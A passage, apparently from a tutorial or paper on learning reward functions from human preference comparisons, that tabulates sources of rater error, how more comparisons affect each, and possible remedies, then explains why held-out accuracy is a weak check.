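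| Source of error | Effect of more comparisons from the same raters | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few answers | The error shrinks towards zero | More comparisons |
| Random slips | The scatter shrinks, but gaps in reward still look too small | A preference model that includes a slip rate |
| Choosing by regret when the program assumes summed reward | The fit settles on the advantage function | A regret model, or a different question |
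| False beliefs about the agent or environment | The belief becomes a stable part of the reward | Correcting the belief, or modelling it |
| A detail that most raters miss | The wrong order becomes more certain | Clearer clips, or other raters |
| Different goals | The fit settles on a compromise | A separate reward function for each group |
| A majority who answer backwards | The reward stays reversed | Independent evidence about which raters to trust |

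Held-out accuracy is a weak check on most of these errors because the held-out choices come from the same people, with the same habits and beliefs. It can help choose between preference models, as it did for summed reward and regret, but it cannot separate two explanations that predict the same choices. A rater who thinks the ground near a hole is slippery and one who dislikes walking there will choose the same routes. Asking raters how likely the elf is to slip, as Shaheen and colleagues did, can distinguish the two explanations.
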